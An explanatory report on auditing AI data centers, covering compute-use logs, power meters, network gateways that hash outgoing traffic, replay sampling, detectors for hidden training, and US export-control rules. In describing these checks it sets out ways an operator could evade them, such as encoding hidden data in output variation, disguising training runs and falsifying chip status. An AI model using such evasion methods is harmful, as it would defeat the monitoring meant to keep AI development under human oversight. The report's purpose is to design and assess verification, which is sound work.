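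The figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. In each training step, the chips run the model forward on some data, then work backward to calculate how to adjust the model. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass and uses intermediate results from it. To save memory, developers often discard some of these results and recompute them when needed. If they recompute all of them, the chips do about a third more work, so a run that the developer correctly declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.33 × 10²⁵ operations on the hardware.

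The European Commission lets developers leave safety tests, failed experiments and this repeated work out of their estimates, but they must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Even an honest operator's log will therefore add up to more than the training runs its customers declare. The auditor needs an explanation for each part of the difference, because an operator could describe a hidden job as recomputation.

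Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much recomputation an operator may do for each declared operation. The strictest version would ban recomputation, which would make training considerably less efficient. They also warn that a developer could pad its code with unnecessary instructions, so that a small job appears to account for a lot of computing.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the true figure is within 30% of it. That margin seems reasonable for deciding whether a model belongs in a legal category, especially before training has finished. But it would be far too loose for a site's accounts, because 30% of a year's computing at the example site is enough for nearly 38 runs at the EU threshold.

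### Checking the total against chips and bills

The provider supplies all the figures in a compute provisioning audit. An auditor can start checking them with the chip inventory, which limits how much computing the site could have done. The example site has 876 million chip-hours in a year. A job on chips missing from the inventory, or two jobs using the same chip at full speed at the same time, would mean the records contain an error.

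Baker and colleagues describe how an auditor could check whether the declared jobs account for all the chip use. The auditor counts the hours during which chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, then estimates how many chip-hours the declared jobs would have taken if they had run efficiently. Any active hours beyond that are treated as unexplained. The auditor would also need to confirm that the declared jobs really ran, for instance by rerunning parts of them.

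The result depends heavily on the utilization the auditor assumes. If the declared jobs at the example site add up to 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the auditor assumes 50% utilization, the jobs account for 701 million chip-hours. Another 175 million then look unexplained, even though the operator has hidden nothing and is running its chips at 40%. If the auditor instead assumes 40% and the operator has secretly reached 50%, the operator can finish the declared work in 80% of the expected time and use the rest for something else.

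Baker and colleagues would set the assumed figure close to the best that similar jobs have achieved. They suggest that the auditor could help an inefficient operator reach it, and possibly pay compensation. If hours remain unexplained, the auditor could ask for clarification before investigating the site more closely. An operator might also have good reasons for low utilization, such as giving users faster answers.

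Bills are more useful as evidence when the auditor gets them from the customer as well as the provider. A provider that deletes a job from its log would then have to persuade the customer to hide the invoice. This check doesn't work when one company owns the chips and develops the models, because it has no reason to bill itself accurately. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports, and call for more outside scrutiny of such arrangements.

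### What a power meter can add

Power meters can help detect hidden training, but it is harder to use them to measure how much computing took place. Operations differ in how much energy they use, so an auditor cannot simply convert the electricity consumed into FLOP. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a perfectly accurate and secure meter could miss.

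In measurements on A100 chips, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. Multiplying by zero used especially little energy. A cheat could therefore run its declared job on numbers that need little energy, let the auditor believe that they need more, and use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work that used the least energy, multiplying 8-bit zeros, took only 0.51 picojoules per operation.

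The chip's idle power gives the cheat more room. It varied between about 60 and 101 watts once Kimpson and colleagues allowed for measurement error, and the auditor can't tell which idle state the chip was in. This adds a fixed amount of possible hidden work, 0.26 in the formula below. Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job takes up, and the results are fractions of the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

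Limit set by energy = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

Limit set by time = (1 − h) × 2

The hidden work has to fit within both limits. A bigger declared job gives the cheat more energy use to conceal the hidden work in, but less time to do it. The factor of 2 comes from the chip handling 8-bit numbers twice as fast. The two limits are equal when the declared job uses 42% of the chip's capacity. At that point the cheat could hide up to 1.16 times as much work as the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, so the meter hardly constrains the cheat.

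This worst case assumes that the cheat can combine the lowest idle power with the declared and hidden work that use the least energy. Kimpson and colleagues also built a real attack, in which they ran an honest job and then a dishonest one that used the same total energy but hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The most that a cheat could hide in practice is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity.

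An auditor can bring the worst-case figure down to 0.34 by rerunning the declared job on a similar chip to measure how much energy it needs. However, the auditor must know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and no method of checking that is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, the figure stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the hidden work resembled real language-model computation, which uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation in the two versions they measured. The figure fell to 0.071, and to 0.059 when they ruled out the idle power of a chip that had not yet started work. It seems fair to exclude multiplication by zero, since nobody can train a model with it, but two measured versions are weak evidence for a general minimum.

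If the 0.059 figure held for all 100,000 chips in the example, a cheat could still hide about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for 18 training runs at the EU threshold. This is only a rough estimate, because the measurements come from individual chips of one model, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their calculation to a whole facility.

A power meter may be more useful for checking activity than for measuring FLOP. A server that the log lists as idle for a week should draw only idle power that week. Meters on individual servers work better for this than one meter for the building, which also measures the power used by cooling and networking equipment. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and could compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. EU rules already require data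 centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy use, as Heim and colleagues point out, so auditors there have an annual figure to start from.

### Idle chips, other work and other clouds

A log that lists only jobs makes it hard to tell an idle chip from one doing unrecorded work, so it helps to record a status for every chip every hour, such as running, idle, broken or under maintenance. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something may break every half hour, so the auditor should expect many "broken" entries. But an operator could also use false entries to hide work. If it reported 3% of the chips as broken all year and secretly ran them at 40% utilization, they could perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor could ask to see a random sample of the chips reported as broken, or check that they drew no power.

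Some customers use accelerators for graphics or scientific simulations, such as climate simulations, and the chip-hours these take up can't be matched to any AI model. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with such jobs. The customer could move them to ordinary processors, or let the auditor inspect them openly if they are not sensitive. The auditor could also develop a way to rerun parts of a simulation, or judge from the code or the movement of data that the job was not AI. Moving the jobs seems simplest if they are only a small part of the site's work.

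A provider can't tell from its own totals whether a customer is also using other clouds. A customer could buy 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each of two providers and exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but neither provider's report would show this. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need a system for providers to share information, similar to the one US banks use to detect fraud. That system would also depend on identity checks, since the customer could use a different company name at each provider.

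Heim and colleagues recommend recording the speed of the hardware a customer has as well as the total FLOP, because a developer could stay below each provider's limit by training a model partway with one and continuing with another. The developer would still need a large cluster at each stage, which the providers could notice. Records of data leaving the site might show the transfer, although a large file isn't necessarily a partly trained model.

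### Protecting and keeping the log

The operator writes the log and may later want to change it. In an append-only log, the software accepts new entries but provides no way to edit or delete old ones. An employee who finds a mistake adds a correction, and the original entry stays. Someone who controls the computer may still be able to bypass the software.

A chain of hashes makes such tampering easier to detect, but not if the operator holds the only copy. The operator could then change an entry, recalculate every later hash and hand over a consistent chain. To prevent this, the operator can send the latest hash to the auditor every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the customers, but if the operator later changes an entry it covers, the chain will no longer produce the hash that the auditor has.

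None of this helps if the operator planned ahead and recorded a false figure, such as 30% utilization, from the start. The true figure would have to come from counters on chips the operator controls, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant monitoring this would require. Avellar and Grunewald rate their audit's effectiveness as medium, meaning it provides real assurance but a sophisticated cheat could get around it. That rating seems right for a provider with little to gain from lying about its customers, but rather generous for one that trains its own models.

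The log is small enough to keep for years. One entry per minute for each of 100,000 chips, at 100 bytes an entry, comes to about 5 terabytes a year, which would fit on a single large disk. The evidence behind the entries is harder to keep. An auditor who wants to rerun part of a job needs the model and its inputs, which may include medical records or private conversations. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will not store such data.

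Baker and colleagues propose keeping this material for only a short time, perhaps a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Another option is to keep a random sample. The operator sends the auditor a hash of each record, the auditor picks some of the hashes without knowing what the records contain, and the operator keeps only the matching records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. But if the operator deletes the unselected records within days, the auditor must choose samples throughout the year, even if the reports are due only twice a year.

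### Reporting rules in the United States and the EU

The United States briefly had broad compute reporting rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and a sufficiently fast network. The 100,000-chip site in the example is exactly at the speed threshold. The order also called for cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and in early 2024 the department proposed rules that would make providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

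Heim and colleagues noted at the time that the order gave no method for checking developers' reports, and suggested using cloud providers' records to do so. The government never did this, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the duty to report large training runs.

As of July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions on cloud services to an export license, and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate remote access more generally. Foreign data centers that hold a special authorization to import American chips must already keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. Those logs help an auditor count the chips but not measure how much computing they did.

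In the EU, the developer has to estimate its model's training compute and document the assumptions behind the estimate. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would make a data center's accounts easier to check. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 8% of the example site's yearly computing, compared with 0.8% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so an operator would find it much harder to pass off as a rounding error.

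## Checking that restricted workloads were not run

Proving that a forbidden job never ran is harder than proving that a job did run, because the operator has to account for everything its chips did. Any chip time missing from the logs could have been used for the forbidden job. Adding up the logged compute leaves less room for an unlogged run, but an operator could also log a forbidden run under a false label. The auditor therefore needs evidence of what the jobs were as well as how much compute they used.

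### Wording a restriction so that someone can check it

How hard it is to check that a restricted workload was not run depends on how the restriction is worded. Baker and colleagues argue that their methods can verify compliance with a rule if its drafters define it in terms of measurable properties of models, data and code. The restrictions below are invented examples.

| Restriction by | Hard to check | Easier to check | What the auditor examines |
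|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No very powerful models | No training job above 10²⁵ FLOP | Logs and samples of jobs |
| Purpose | No work on weapons | No model that passes an agreed test of weapons knowledge | The trained models |
| Customer | No hostile users | No service to companies on a named list or their subsidiaries | Identity checks and bills |
| Data | No military data | At least 90% of training data comes from approved datasets | Hashes of the datasets |

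Limits on the size of a workload are the easiest to check, since a big job needs a lot of chip time. Limits on its purpose are the hardest, because nothing in the hardware shows whether a question about a virus came from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Drafters therefore have to base these limits on something an auditor can test instead of on purpose itself.

Baker and colleagues think their methods could check a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little compute. They have a similar worry about limits on military models, since a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

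A checkable rule can still be bad, for instance if its limit on training has become too generous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rule as a separate, unsolved problem.

### A gateway that hashes all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose checking a data center where its network meets the outside world. They reason that a hidden job is much less useful if its results can't leave the building. Their design puts a gateway device on every data link into or out of a site that answers users' requests.

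An answer on its way to a user would go through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that the operator could use to carry hidden messages, such as some of the addressing information. It fills them with random numbers. The operator and the auditor both contribute to these numbers, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.
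2. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to send messages through their timing.
3. It computes a hash of the content of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the auditor.
4. The operator stores the content, with a note of which requests produced it.
5. Later, the auditor picks a hash. The operator sends the matching requests and answers to a separate, secure cluster, which runs the declared model again and checks that it produces the same traffic.

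Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two requests produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. To reproduce the first hash, the operator has to look up both requests.

Neither side needs to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, an optical part that sends some of the light down a second fiber, gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives. The operator can then confirm that only hashes leave the site. Cankaya and colleagues prefer this setup to a chip that both sides trust, citing a survey that found no single technique sufficient to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design and manufacture.

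Hashes of very short records could reveal confidential data. A language model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so an auditor could hash each one in advance and identify the token in a one-token record by looking up its hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

They also estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. If every token were sent in its own 200-byte wrapper, the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site. More efficient packaging could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude. Customers' privacy looks like a bigger obstacle than cost.

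### What the gateway leaves out

The gateway doesn't stop a hidden job from running. An operator could train a forbidden model on the site, use it there for its own research and send out a one-line conclusion. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every tiny leak, and say the defense against a hidden job combined with a tiny leak is a separate check on how busy the chips are. The gateway alone is therefore better evidence that no large forbidden model left the site than that nobody trained one there.

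Their design leaves it to others to judge whether the declared jobs comply with the rules, look for undeclared data centers, and guard the building against other ways of communicating, such as radio. It also does not limit hidden messages coming into the site.

The most serious remaining leak is through the answers. Even when the operator is honest, a replay can differ slightly from the original, so the auditor has to tolerate small variations. A dishonest operator could choose among those variations to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 busy chips, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

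The gateway is still only a design, but its main parts exist. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar network taps to record the exact time of trades. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

Taps on the links between chips inside a cluster would provide evidence about the jobs themselves, but they would have to handle far more data. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists open engineering questions, including whether the light is still strong enough after a splitter divides it. He suggests starting with a demonstration on an inference-only cluster.

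### How many samples are enough

An auditor can't replay everything, so the strength of the check depends on sampling. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of records that are false | 300 samples | 3,200 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
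| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, an auditor who takes 3,200 samples has a 96% chance of detecting 0.1% misreporting. The total number of records makes no difference, so a huge site requires no more samples than a small one.

Sampling is almost useless for finding a single bad record. If each record is an answer of 1,000 tokens, the site with 100,000 chips produces ten million records in 50 seconds. Checking a sample of 3,200 would find a single forbidden answer about 0.03% of the time. Enforcing a rule against individual harmful answers therefore requires a filter that checks every answer as the model produces it.

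Random sampling can catch large jobs if the auditor samples chip time rather than log entries. A training run that occupies 5,000 chips for two months might be one entry in a log alongside millions of short jobs, so an auditor who picks entries at random will probably miss it. The auditor should pick a random chip and a random moment, and check what that chip was doing. A job that uses 1% of the site's compute then has a 1% chance of turning up in each draw, and a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 300 draws. At the site in the previous section, where a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 0.8% of a year's computing, the auditor would need about 380 draws for the same 95% chance, or roughly one a day.

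These draws have to come from the chip inventory and the compute-use log, because a hidden training run may send nothing out of the building, and the gateway would then have no hash of it to sample.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every false record. If a replay misses a false record half the time, the auditor needs about 600 draws instead of 300. Honest errors can also look like falsification. If ordinary faults have lost or damaged 0.1% of an operator's records, a sample of 3,200 will turn up about three failures, the same as if the operator had falsified 0.1% of them. The two sides need to agree beforehand how many failures are normal and what happens when there are more.

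### Replaying a job when the output varies

Language models often give different answers to the same request, even on the same equipment, partly because of rounding. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up very long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests they are handling. A tiny difference in the result can change which token the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer.

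*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to always pick its most likely token. Most services also deliberately add randomness when choosing tokens. To account for this, the paper's method has the operator and the auditor generate their random numbers from the same starting number, or seed, so that only rounding can make their results differ. The auditor then gives the stored answer to a trusted copy of the model and checks, token by token, whether the copy would have made the same choice. Checking takes less computing time than generating because the model can process the whole answer at once.

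More than 98% of tokens matched in the experiments, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. With 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect whether a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. It was less sensitive when the auditor had to accept results from different types of chip. In that case, a small change in how randomly one of the models chose its tokens was hard to distinguish from the variation expected from an honest provider.

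A single different token changes the hash, so a replay that matches 98% of the original's tokens will not produce the same hash. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a replayed answer of 100 tokens would be identical to the original only 13% of the time. An auditor who tolerates small differences would therefore check that the stored original produces the recorded hash exactly and that the replay is close enough to the original.

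Making outputs exactly repeatable would remove the need for tolerance and most of the opportunity to smuggle data. Forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order makes outputs repeatable but slows the chips down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to avoid much of this slowdown by generating tokens at normal speed, checking them afterward and redoing those that don't match. Cankaya and colleagues also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released software for exactly repeatable outputs in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. The slowdown therefore seems to be becoming less of an obstacle to replay.

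Cryptographic proofs could replace the replay, but they were still extremely slow in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

### A cluster that both sides trust

The replay needs to run on computers that both the operator and the auditor trust, because the operator won't send its model to the auditor's computers and the auditor has no reason to trust the operator's. Baker and colleagues say that one of the field's open tasks is to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

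The cluster could be small if it only checked inference. A sample of 3,200 answers with 1,000 tokens each comes to 3.2 million tokens, which a single chip producing 2,000 tokens per second could generate in 27 minutes. A large model would need more chips to hold it, but still very few compared with the site. Checking training is more demanding. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need at least 20 hours to replay one hour of a job that used 20,000, so the auditor would have to sample much shorter pieces. The operator would also have to keep the training data and a saved copy of the model from just before each piece.

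Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the auditor might not need to trust the replay hardware if network taps controlled everything that went in and out of it. Either way, the practical work is behind the theory. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarizes a progress review in which Amodo Design found that the algorithms had advanced significantly, but graded the security of replay servers, the installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track". Nobody had started systematic attempts to break the replay method.

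### Recognizing training by its power use

An auditor could also try to recognize forbidden work from outside the job, without seeing its data. Training is hard to disguise completely because the backward pass makes it take about three times as much computing per token as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to classify jobs from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise jobs and retrained the software to recognize the disguised jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single chip. The table also includes the facility-level detector, described earlier, that Kimpson and colleagues tested on simulated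 data.

| Study | Measurement | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip, once per second | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on power cables, 10 million times per second | 1,610 recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
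| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility meter, at least twice per second | Simulated power data | At least 96% of training detected | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% in a day |

In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, which explains much of the low figure. The software did best against disguised jobs that ran on several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging for data centers because large training runs need many chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

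Their method works only if the operator can't forge the readings, which today pass through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the auditor. The disguises they tried also cut training speed by 28–69%. But someone would have to install and guard the probes, and a test on one chip in a laboratory is weak evidence about 100,000 chips in a data center.

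False alarms limit what these detectors can prove. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3% of other work for training. At a site with 1,000 inference jobs and one hidden training job, it would probably find the hidden job but also flag about 31 of the inference jobs. Kimpson and colleagues note that their detector responds to a regular rhythm in power use, which some large batches of inference also produce. Detectors may be most useful for choosing which jobs to replay.

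These detectors suit a site whose operator has promised to do no training. At a site where some training is legal, they would raise alarms constantly. A power meter alone also can't confirm that the declared job is the one that ran.

Timed puzzles are another way to check chips that the operator reports as idle. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested puzzles that occupy a chip's processors or memory. An auditor could send such a puzzle at a random moment, and a late answer would suggest the chip was busy with something else. The puzzles use power and chip time. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use, not proof.

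### Limiting bandwidth between chips

Limiting communication between chips could prevent large training runs instead of detecting them, because training needs fast links across many more chips than inference does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes arranging chips in fixed "pods", with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside. A more flexible version would set an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

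Suppose two pods try to train a model together over a link of one gigabit per second, and the model has one trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Each exchange of updates would move about 2 terabytes and take 4.4 hours, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates roughly every second. An answer of 1,000 tokens would cross the same link in under two milliseconds, even with the wasteful packaging that Cankaya and colleagues assume.

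The size of the pod then limits what anyone can train inside it. A pod of 256 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization, performs about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector could check the cables and switches without seeing any of the customer's data.

This approach becomes weaker as developers learn to train with less communication. If the two pods exchanged updates every thousand steps instead of every step, the link would slow training about 17-fold instead of 16,000-fold, and compressing the updates would reduce the slowdown further. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that such methods can make each machine's computing and network use look the same as that of ordinary non-AI work. Scher and Thiergart also expect progress in distributed training to make many verification methods easier to evade. Any cap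 would need regular tightening, and it would be no use at a site that trains large models legally.

### Attestation and its limits

With attestation, an auditor could check more directly what software a chip is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on recent Nvidia hardware. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can compare this measurement with that of an approved program. The accelerators release the session keys only after these checks succeed, and encryption protects the data on the links between chips.

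An auditor could approve a program that runs one model and cannot train, then ask for attestations that the chips had started it. If the approved program can run any code a customer supplies, though, the auditor learns very little about the job from the attestation. A chip that the operator starts with attestation turned off produces no attestation. To support a claim about a whole site, the operator would need attestations that cover every chip in the inventory at all times.

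The bigger problem is that manufacturers designed this protection for customers who rent cloud machines. These customers want to keep data secret from the provider's software, but trust the provider to keep intruders away from the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. When an auditor checks for restricted workloads, however, the company under suspicion has physical access to the chips.

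Monfared and colleagues report that Nvidia's system is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have broken its protection at low cost. They add that even high-end chips like the H100 have no built-in log that the operator can't alter. In an agreement between rival countries, one government would have to trust a chip manufacturer based in the other. Baker and colleagues think that security features on the chip could eventually show most clearly how it is used, but that insecure chips might need replacing first.

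Attestation therefore seems useful now for commercial contracts, where the operator has a reputation to protect and little reason to tamper with its own hardware. It is much weaker evidence when the party being checked is a government, unless inspectors also guard the machines.

### When training looks like use

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which many of these checks assume are separate activities. The model produces many answers through inference, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

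Suppose that during reinforcement learning the model writes ten answers for every one it learns from. If writing an answer takes one unit of computing and learning from it takes three, then 10 of every 13 units, or 77%, go to inference. Inference's share of chip time is probably higher still, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. An honest developer's run would resemble a disguise that Rahman and Tajdari tested, in which they diluted training with up to twenty times as much inference. Their software detected 87–100% of previously unseen disguises of this general type, so reinforcement learning may be detectable. But the auditor still has to decide how much of the job counts as training.

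*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and finished models gain more from longer computation.

A better-worded size limit could count all the computing that contributes to a model, including the computing used to generate the answers it learns from, much as the European Commission already counts synthetic data. A rule for inference-only sites could forbid any change to a model's weights. The operator would register a hash of each model, and the auditor would replay sampled answers with the registered version. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that this would expose a crude substitution quickly, though a lightly retrained model might be harder to spot. The auditor would have to take these samples from chip time inside the site, because answers a model produces for its own training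 never pass through the gateway.

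## Export-control checks on AI data centers

Governments already inspect some AI data centers and chip warehouses, mainly to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and American officials sometimes visit foreign buyers after delivery, mostly to check where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them. These checks are narrower than a treaty inspector's. But smugglers have a lot of money at stake, so export control offers some of the best evidence of how well such checks work against people trying to cheat.

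### Checking buyers and their owners

An exporter needs a license from BIS, the US export-control agency, to ship advanced AI chips to China. It also needs one to sell them to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Group D:5, include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each customer, since the rule treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia as Chinese.

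Before a sale, the buyer signs an end-use statement declaring who will use the chips and for what. The exporter, BIS or an auditor can compare the statement with the license, the invoice and the shipping papers. These documents can be forged, and they get harder to follow as chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server makers and some through distributors, who usually supply a large and scattered network of resellers.

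If a reseller diverts chips, Nvidia or the server maker is liable only if it had "knowledge" that this would happen. But BIS's guidance requires exporters to ask questions when they see warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. It also says they may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans.

Most exporters collect only basic information, such as a company's address, incorporation date and financial statements. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald propose fuller identity checks for high-risk sales, covering shareholders, executives, parent companies and the address of each facility. Suppose a Singapore company orders 5,000 chips. It is not on any government blacklist, but a Chinese firm owns it through a holding company. An exporter could find the Chinese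 parent by searching ownership records, if they are accurate, but not by searching blacklists. Neither search can show what the buyer does with the chips after delivery.

A BIS rule from January 2026 makes some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its own users to prevent unauthorized remote access. This seems a weak safeguard, because the buyer may have little reason to turn users away.

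### The Data Center Validated End User program

A foreign data center can avoid licensing each shipment separately if BIS approves it in advance. BIS's *Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up this program for data centers outside the embargoed countries. Applicants must list their current and potential customers and describe their physical security, network, staff access rules and plans for logging and monitoring. They must also state how much computing each intended use requires, which BIS could compare with later reports. The host country's government must also give assurances.

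BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as a limit on how much computing power the data center provides to companies of concern. The operator must allow American officials to visit and review its records. Twice a year, it also sends BIS a report that includes, as appropriate:

- its current inventory of the chips and other equipment it received under the program;
- when each delivery arrived and who received it;
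- a description of how it is using its computing power;
- a list of current customers and what they use.

These reports are the closest thing in US export rules to a compute-use log, but the operator describes the use in its own words and BIS doesn't ask for FLOP totals. The report for January through June isn't due until July 15, so BIS might not learn of a training run that ended in late January until almost six months later.

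BIS expected only ten applications when it created the program. It revised the program in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. *New BIS License Types C76*, a notice to exporters, announced two new kinds of validated end user under that rule, Universal and National. But BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission probably returns the program to roughly its 2024 form. In August 2026 Avellar and Grunewald described the program's inventory logs and semi-annual reports as current requirements.

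### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in another country. Since 2009, BIS had held that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap by regulating the chips that provide the service.

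An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies to data centers anywhere in the world. If a data center takes on such customers after it receives its chips, the owner or operator needs a license. BIS will review applications case by case. Data centers, exporters and foreign chip factories must check their customers thoroughly, including for indirect ownership.

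Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An AI chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 such chips would reach the threshold. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

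The 750-chip limit is less than 0.1% of the capacity of Stargate Abilene. At 40% utilization, 750 chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for models that pose systemic risk. The limit is therefore low enough to matter for training, but an operator could easily miss a customer of that size that hid its ownership.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network. A company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators would apparently stay below it. To detect this, BIS would need to combine customer records from different clouds. Compute provisioning audits have the same problem.

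The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks posts for a social media feed. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on what a job is for, and restrictions of that kind are the hardest to check. A Chinese social media company could genuinely need thousands of chips to run its feed but use some of them to train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption would need a way to tell these jobs apart.

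The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

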